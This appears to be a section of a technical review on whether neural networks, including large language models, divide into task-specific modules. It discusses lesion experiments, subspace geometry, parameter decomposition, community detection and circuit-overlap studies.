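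The two subspaces separate recognising a familiar task from working out a new one, and neither belongs to an individual task. All three common tasks use the first subspace, and the model identifies a task by its position within that subspace. Yan and colleagues found similar geometry in most of the 12 pretrained language models they examined, but didn't lesion subspaces in those models.

### Perpendicular by chance

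Perpendicular directions alone are weak evidence of modules, because random directions in a large space are usually almost perpendicular too. In 128 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.07 in absolute value, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. Yan and colleagues therefore compared their subspaces with random ones and lesioned both.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) relies more heavily on angles. It examines networks that learn several arithmetic tasks through shared layers, with separate output weights for each task. Between tasks, the output weights had cosines below 0.08 and the training adjustments had cosines between 0.15 and 0.28. The paper concludes that the tasks occupy non-overlapping subspaces. The angles are compatible with that, but lesions would provide a stronger test, because the output weights could be nearly perpendicular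 by chance and the training adjustments overlap somewhat.

Training can still favour perpendicular arrangements. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "lazy" learning, which expands the inputs through random connections, from "rich" learning, which builds structured representations of what matters for the task. When decisions depend on context, rich learning can put the tasks in low-dimensional, perpendicular parts of the space. It is slower than lazy learning but more robust.

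### Dividing the weights instead of the activity

Parameter decomposition looks for directions in the space of a network's weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write the whole set of weights as a sum of components. They train the components so that they add up to the original weights, each is as simple as possible, and only a few are needed for any one input.

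In the rewired six-neuron network, the weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons divide neatly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component carries $x_1$ and the second carries $x_2$. Removing the first sets $y_1$ to zero and leaves $y_2$ correct, even though both components connect to both hidden neurons. In this example, each component is also a set of individual weights, so a mask could find it. In general, components can divide a single weight between them, which a mask can't do.

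This approach doesn't need task labels, so it could reveal parts that the analyst didn't think to look for. Braun and colleagues recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including features in superposition, but say the method remains difficult to scale to larger networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaces part of the procedure because the original estimates of which components matter can be unreliable. The newer method learns to predict each component's causal importance and uses simpler components, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains. An analyst would still have to lesion the components and measure performance on each task to find out whether they correspond to tasks, sub-functions or something smaller.

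### More than two tasks

Saha and colleagues separate two functions at a time and leave larger sets of tasks for future work. Testing every pair wouldn't show that each task has its own module. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and performs one of three tasks at a time. Task 1 moves the activity along (1, 0), task 2 along (0, 1) and task 3 along (1, 1). The network computes its output from $h_1$ in task 1, from $h_2$ in task 2, and from their average in task 3.

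An invertible map can separate any two of these tasks perfectly, so all three pairs show a double dissociation. But a lesion that removes task 3 and spares one of the other tasks ruins the remaining one, because two dimensions can't contain three independent subspaces. To find one module per task, an analyst would have to find a single map with a block for every task, then check that lesioning each block spares all the other tasks.

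## When tasks share machinery and no clean partition exists

Imagine a network with three parts, each of which performs one sub-function. One part stores a direction, another reverses a direction, and the third picks the stronger of two stimuli. The network uses them for three tasks:

- Task A: after a delay, respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. This needs the memory and the reversal.
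- Task B: respond immediately in the direction opposite to the stronger of two stimuli. This needs the reversal and the comparison.
- Task C: after a delay, respond towards the stronger of two stimuli. This needs the memory and the comparison.

| Parts silenced | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | fails | works | fails |
| Reversal | fails | fails | works |
| Comparison | works | fails | fails |
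| Memory and reversal | fails | fails | fails |

The network divides cleanly by sub-function, because silencing any one part ruins exactly the two tasks that need it. It doesn't divide cleanly by task, because each part would have to belong to a single task, and every part serves two. For example, if we assign the memory to A, the reversal to B and the comparison to C, silencing the memory still ruins C as well as A, and silencing the reversal ruins A as well as B. Any such assignment captures at most three of the six links between parts and tasks.

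The usual tests give conflicting results for this network. Every pair of tasks shows a double dissociation. For example, silencing the memory ruins A and spares B, while silencing the comparison ruins B and spares A. Pairwise comparisons would therefore suggest one module per task. Masks might suggest that no task has its own module, because task A's subnetwork consists of the memory and the reversal, and removing both ruins all three tasks (last row).

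The analyst can find the real modules by grouping neurons according to which tasks fail without them. But this grouping depends on which tasks the analyst tests. If the analyst left out task B, the reversal would seem to matter only for A and the comparison only for C, so both would look task-specific. And if exactly the same tasks used the memory and the reversal, the table couldn't distinguish those two parts.

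### Why a search can find nothing

An analyst may find no group of neurons whose removal harms one task and spares another. The table lists six possible explanations and a test for each.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks share inputs | Retrain with separate inputs for each task | Separate parts appear |
| The tasks share sub-functions | Add tasks that need only some of the suspected sub-functions | The same lesions now spare some tasks |
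| The network has too little capacity | Train larger networks on the same tasks | Sharing declines as the networks grow |
| The network has redundant copies | Silence groups together | Joint lesions do harm that single ones don't |
| The analyst chose the wrong unit | Search the same network again using weights or directions | Separate parts appear without retraining |
| The method is too weak | Apply it to a similar network with planted modules | It misses those too |

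If the lesions harmed no task, the likely causes are redundancy or a method that picked unimportant neurons. If they harmed every task, redundancy is a poor explanation, and some form of sharing between tasks or a poorly chosen unit is more likely.

Redundancy can be tedious to rule out, because a network with three copies of a part may still work after losing any two. With twenty groups of neurons, testing every pair and triple means 190 and 1,140 removals respectively. Csordás and colleagues ran into redundancy with double addition, where the network could still add after they removed one subnetwork's hidden weights.

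Limited capacity and common sub-functions both produce real sharing between tasks, but only the sharing caused by limited capacity should fade in larger networks. Driscoll and colleagues found shared dynamical motifs that persisted in much larger networks, which suggests that the tasks sharing them have sub-functions in common.

Retraining with separate inputs can explain why a network shares machinery across tasks, but, like Neural Sculpting, it doesn't show which parts the original network had. An analyst who has to work with an existing network can leave its input weights intact and lesion only the later layers.

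The planted modules should be about as separate as the ones the analyst hopes to find. A method that detects two completely unconnected modules could still miss two that exchange a tenth of their signals. The most useful result would be the weakest separation the method can reliably detect.

### Firm boundaries and partial independence

A network may also have real modules that are only partly independent. In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner and colleagues tested whether the boundaries in a partition match differences in what neurons do. They recorded the activity of 100 recurrent neurons, built a graph from the correlations, and found modules using the Louvain algorithm with a signed version of *Q*, which tends to put neurons whose activity rises and falls together in the same module.

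In one task, the network had to decide which of two noisy stimuli had the higher average. The algorithm found four modules. One became more active as the evidence favoured stimulus 1, another as it favoured stimulus 2, and the other two followed the signal that controls when to respond. When the researchers cut the first module's connections to the output neurons, accuracy fell to nearly 0% on trials where stimulus 1 was correct and didn't change on the others. Cutting the second module's connections reduced accuracy only on trials where stimulus 2 was correct.

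The lesioned network scored 0% on a two-choice task, where guessing would give 50%, so it was evidently biased towards one answer. Although the double dissociation looks very clean, it shows that each module pushes the output towards a particular choice, not that the two modules perform different computations.

In another experiment, on 100 networks, the researchers left the output connections intact, gradually cut connections between neurons within a module, and measured how well the network registered a strong input. The damage mostly affected the response to one stimulus. They had defined the modules by the weights from the two stimulus inputs, so part of the separation probably comes from the input wiring. A partition based only on the similarity of input weights also fitted the recurrent activity in an example network fairly well, with a *Q* of 0.33.

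Tanner and colleagues' algorithm puts each neuron in exactly one module, but the modules are independent only to a degree. The researchers call them "nearly decomposable", the economist Herbert Simon's term for systems whose parts are mostly but not entirely separate. Neurons with correlated activity tended to have similar effects when silenced one at a time, but the relationship was loose, with a correlation of 0.59 in a network that had to remember a go or no-go signal and 0.26 in one that compared stimuli.

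A neuron's module can also change with the task. The researchers trained one network on both of these tasks and found that they could identify the current task from the partition alone. A single partition for all tasks would hide these changes. However, different tasks have different inputs, which can change correlations even when every neuron keeps the same role. Lesioning the same neuron in both tasks would show whether its role had changed.

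### Overlapping groups and soft membership

Some clustering methods let a neuron belong to more than one group. With overlapping communities, a neuron can be a full member of several. With soft membership, neuron *i* has a number $u_{ic}$ between 0 and 1 for each community *c*, and these numbers add up to 1. Suppose a neuron in the three-task network contributes to both memory and reversal. A partition can place it in only one of those groups, overlapping communities can include it in both, and soft membership might give it 0.7 for memory and 0.3 for reversal.

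Analysts can also start with a partition and measure how widely each neuron's connections spread across it. The participation coefficient is

$$P_i=1-\sum_c\left(\frac{k_{ic}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where $k_i$ is the neuron's total connection weight and $k_{ic}$ is the part that goes to community *c*. It is 0 if all the neuron's connections go to one community, 0.42 if they divide 70 to 30 between two, and 0.5 if they divide equally.

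These descriptions are often more realistic than a partition but harder to test. An analyst who lesions the memory community must decide what to do with the neuron whose membership is 0.7. Silencing it completely also damages reversal. Reducing its activation by 70% might not remove 70% of its effect, because the next neuron may respond only above a threshold.

Tanner and colleagues raise a similar objection to principal component analysis, which describes activity by the directions in which it varies most. Every neuron has some weight in every direction, so they argue that removing one direction means removing all the neurons. This is a serious problem when studying a brain, but less serious in an artificial network, where Saha and colleagues could erase a chosen direction without silencing any neuron. Researchers can test graded membership if they specify exactly what to remove.

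A bigger drawback of overlapping communities is their flexibility. With three communities, each neuron has three possible assignments under a partition and seven if communities can overlap. Soft membership for 100 neurons has 200 adjustable numbers. A lesion that unexpectedly harms a second task is evidence against a strict partition by task, but an analyst using soft membership can adjust a few numbers to fit the result. A fair test would fix the memberships first, use them to predict the damage from new lesions, and check whether they predict it better than the best partition does.

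Intermediate membership values are also ambiguous. Equal memberships in three communities could mean that a neuron serves all three, or that there was no good basis for assigning it to any of them. Silencing the neuron might help distinguish these cases. If it serves all three, silencing it should somewhat impair each community's function, unless other neurons compensate.

### Skills and module communities in language models

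Bhandari and colleagues apply community detection to much larger networks, the related language models Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. Each "module" in their study is one of a model's weight matrices, such as a matrix in a layer's attention mechanism.

To link these matrices to abilities, the researchers took 53 cognitive skills from the psychological literature and sampled up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets. GPT-3.5 listed the skills that each question requires. They then pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each matrix survived. The strength of the link between skill *i* and matrix *k* is

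$$S_{ik}=\sum_j N_{ij}\,(1-|\Delta_j|)\,f_{jk}$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of questions in dataset *j* that need the skill, $\Delta_j$ is the change in accuracy after pruning, and $f_{jk}$ is the fraction of the matrix's weights that survived. Two matrices have a strong edge if they have strong links to the same skills, and two skills have a strong edge if they have strong links to the same matrices.

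The researchers compared the communities of skills with four psychological categories: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, which is chance level, for every model and every amount of pruning. The communities of matrices did differ in their mixture of skills.

The method could produce a chance-level result even if the model had skill modules. If pruning left much the same weights for every dataset, each skill would have the same pattern of links, multiplied by the number of questions that need it. The chance term in *Q* would then account for every edge between skills, so every partition would score 0 and the communities would be arbitrary. The surviving weights did differ between groups of datasets, but adding up 174 datasets can blur those differences, especially when skills such as reasoning appear in many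 of them. Errors in GPT-3.5's labels would blur them further.

Most matrices had participation coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0. These values need to be compared with those from shuffled graphs before they are taken as evidence of extensive cooperation between communities, because a dense graph with no meaningful communities would give similar values. A node whose connections spread evenly over four equal communities has a coefficient of 0.75, and over ten it has 0.9.

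The study's most direct test of function used fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. The researchers matched datasets to communities with similar skill profiles. For each dataset, they fine-tuned either the matching community alone, an equally large random set of matrices, or all the matrices. Fine-tuning all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Fine-tuning the matching community changed its weights the most but was no more accurate than fine-tuning the random set.

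This is evidence against using the communities to choose which weights to train, but only weak evidence against specialisation. The random sets weren't very random, because each replacement was a matrix of the same type from one or two layers away, and neighbouring layers may have similar functions. Fine-tuning also tests where a model can learn something new, which may differ from where it already performs a skill. Lesioning each community and testing all the skills would test specialisation more directly.

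### Circuits that share components

Another line of research identifies a circuit for each task and then compares the circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. The components are usually attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately.

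Early evidence of substantial reuse came from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which studied two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In indirect object identification, a sentence might mention Mary and John and then say that John gave something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. In the Colored Objects task, the model reads a list of objects and has to give the colour of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads.

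The researchers also intervened on the heads and concluded that the two circuits work in largely the same way. That result is better evidence of shared computation than the 78% figure. Both tasks require the model to pick out a word from the prompt and repeat it, so they could plausibly share a process.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as subject–verb agreement, and five tested reasoning, facts or keeping track of a situation. For each task, the researchers estimated the importance of every connection and found the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. Subject–verb agreement needed 0.7% of the connections on average, and the Colored Objects task needed 3%.

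The median intersection over union (IoU) between the circuits for different tasks was 0.11, which is low but well above the roughly 0.01 expected for two random circuits with 2% of the connections each. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country a capital belongs to had an IoU of 0.43. The circuits for indirect object identification, Colored Objects and a task that tracks the contents of boxes had an average IoU of 0.27.

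To find out whether a shared circuit could do shared work, Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. They kept the circuit's normal activity and gave everything outside it activity from an altered input with a different answer. The score is

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\varnothing}{m-m_\varnothing}$$

where $m_C$ is the circuit's performance, *m* is the whole model's, and $m_\varnothing$ is the model's performance on the altered input. The median was 0.11 between tasks about linguistic form and 0.14 between the others. Across the two groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The three tasks with an average IoU of 0.27 no longer formed a clear group, so sharing more connections didn't reliably make circuits interchangeable.

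A low score doesn't rule out shared computation. In the three-task network, A's circuit contains the memory that C needs but lacks the comparison, so it fails at C even though the memory works the same way in both tasks. Running a whole circuit on another task tests whether the circuits can replace each other. To test the shared part alone, an analyst could copy the memory's activity from a trial of A into a trial of C. If both tasks use the memory in the same way, the network should respond as if it had stored the copied direction.

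All ten tasks use English sentences, which might have explained some of the overlap. Hanna and colleagues added arithmetic problems and the repetition of random tokens, two tasks that don't use ordinary language. They tested the arithmetic in only one model. The average IoU between the new tasks and the tasks about linguistic form was 0.09, close to the earlier median, so the English sentences don't seem to be the main reason for the overlap.

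Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, which made up much of the shared machinery. When the researchers excluded the network that all the circuits shared, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if at least half of every circuit consisted of connections common to all circuits, every pair would have an IoU of at least a third. The excluded network may have included more than those common connections.

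The amount of overlap also depends on how important a component must be to count. *K-MSHC* (2025) found that the attention heads for grammar and arithmetic in Gemma-9B overlapped by about 20% when it counted weaker heads, but the strongest heads overlapped very little. A single percentage can't describe both the main components for each task and the many that contribute only slightly.

### Whole components and single neurons

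*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether a task's circuit matters more for that task than for others. The study used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

Their main method, EAP-IG, compares an input *x* with an altered version $x'$ that has a different answer. It estimates the importance of component *c* as

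$$\hat e_c=\big(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial a_c}$$

$a_c$ is the component's activity, and $L_k$ measures the model's preference for the correct answer at one of *m* points between the two inputs. The product estimates how much that preference would change if the analyst replaced the component's activity. A second method, RelP, uses a modified slope meant to track importance through the layers more accurately.

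For each of 1,000 examples, the researchers selected the top 10% of components. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half the examples. They repeated the procedure with single neurons from the MLP blocks. The table shows how much of each example's selection belonged to the task's circuit, and how much more accuracy a task lost when they silenced its own circuit than when they silenced another task's.

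| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's selection in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average extra loss from the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of components were consistent across examples of a task but barely specific to that task. Two tasks' circuits had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.56 when found with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, and those for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for the easy and hard science questions. But most of the neurons that mattered for one example didn't matter for other examples of the same task.

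The choice of unit makes some of the component overlap unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. The top tenth is about 23 components, and with EAP-IG more than 90% of the components in the two Gemma models' circuits were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 21 of the 26 blocks must share at least 16, so their IoU over MLP blocks is more than 0.6. Two tasks could use different neurons in every shared block and still appear to share most of their machinery.

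The choice of method affects the measured overlap just as much. For the same task, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found had an IoU of only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, so two different tasks studied with EAP-IG looked more alike than one task studied with both methods. This poor agreement also makes the low overlap between different tasks' neuron circuits weaker evidence of separation. The lesions are better evidence, because unreliable selection alone wouldn't explain why lesioning a task's own circuit lowered its performance by nearly 30 points more than lesioning another task's circuit.

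Even so, task-specific neurons don't necessarily perform a task-specific computation. Some may respond to the fixed wording of a task's prompts. Li and Subramani could test this by finding a circuit using prompts with one wording, then silencing it on prompts with another. Indirect object identification is also an exception to the overall pattern, because silencing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

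In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. The shared components look more like general support for processing text than an algorithm that the six tasks have in common.

Removing the shared components didn't reveal clean task modules either. Silencing the components that belonged to only one of two circuits usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that circuit's own task. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

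Tasks that share an answer format create a similar problem. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected attention heads on a symbolic version of a task and tested them on a version in ordinary language. The heads had some of the same effects, which is evidence that the model partly reuses them. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might combine evidence in both or only help produce the answer. Changing the answer format in one version would help distinguish these possibilities.

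### Efficient sharing or crude tools

An engineer would expect tasks to share parts, because reuse requires fewer of them. Ten sub-functions can form 45 different pairs, so a network that reuses them can perform 45 tasks that each need a different pair. A network with separate copies for every task would need 90. Li and Subramani suggest that reuse could also help language models generalise, because the same operations for retrieving and combining information can work in unfamiliar contexts. If they're right, overlap between circuits is worth studying in itself, and finding it shouldn't count as a failed search for modules.

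A network may not share machinery between tasks even when sharing would be more efficient. Csordás and colleagues trained networks that learned two adders when one would have been enough. Driscoll and colleagues found stronger evidence of sharing in recurrent networks, where a single lesion disrupted the same step in several tasks and the networks could reuse frozen weights for new tasks.

In language models, much of the overlap between tasks in whole components comes from crude tools, and it largely disappears when researchers examine neurons instead. Saha and colleagues used learned directions to separate information about syntax from information about meaning where groups of neurons had failed. In one Gemma model, Li and Subramani also built circuits from features that a separate network had learned to extract from the model's activity, but these were about as specific to their tasks as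 neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

Model size may also be part of the explanation. Li and Subramani point out that models larger than theirs might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent across examples and distinct between tasks. Researchers could test this by repeating the lesions on several sizes of the same model family, as long as they also checked whether their methods agree equally well at every size.
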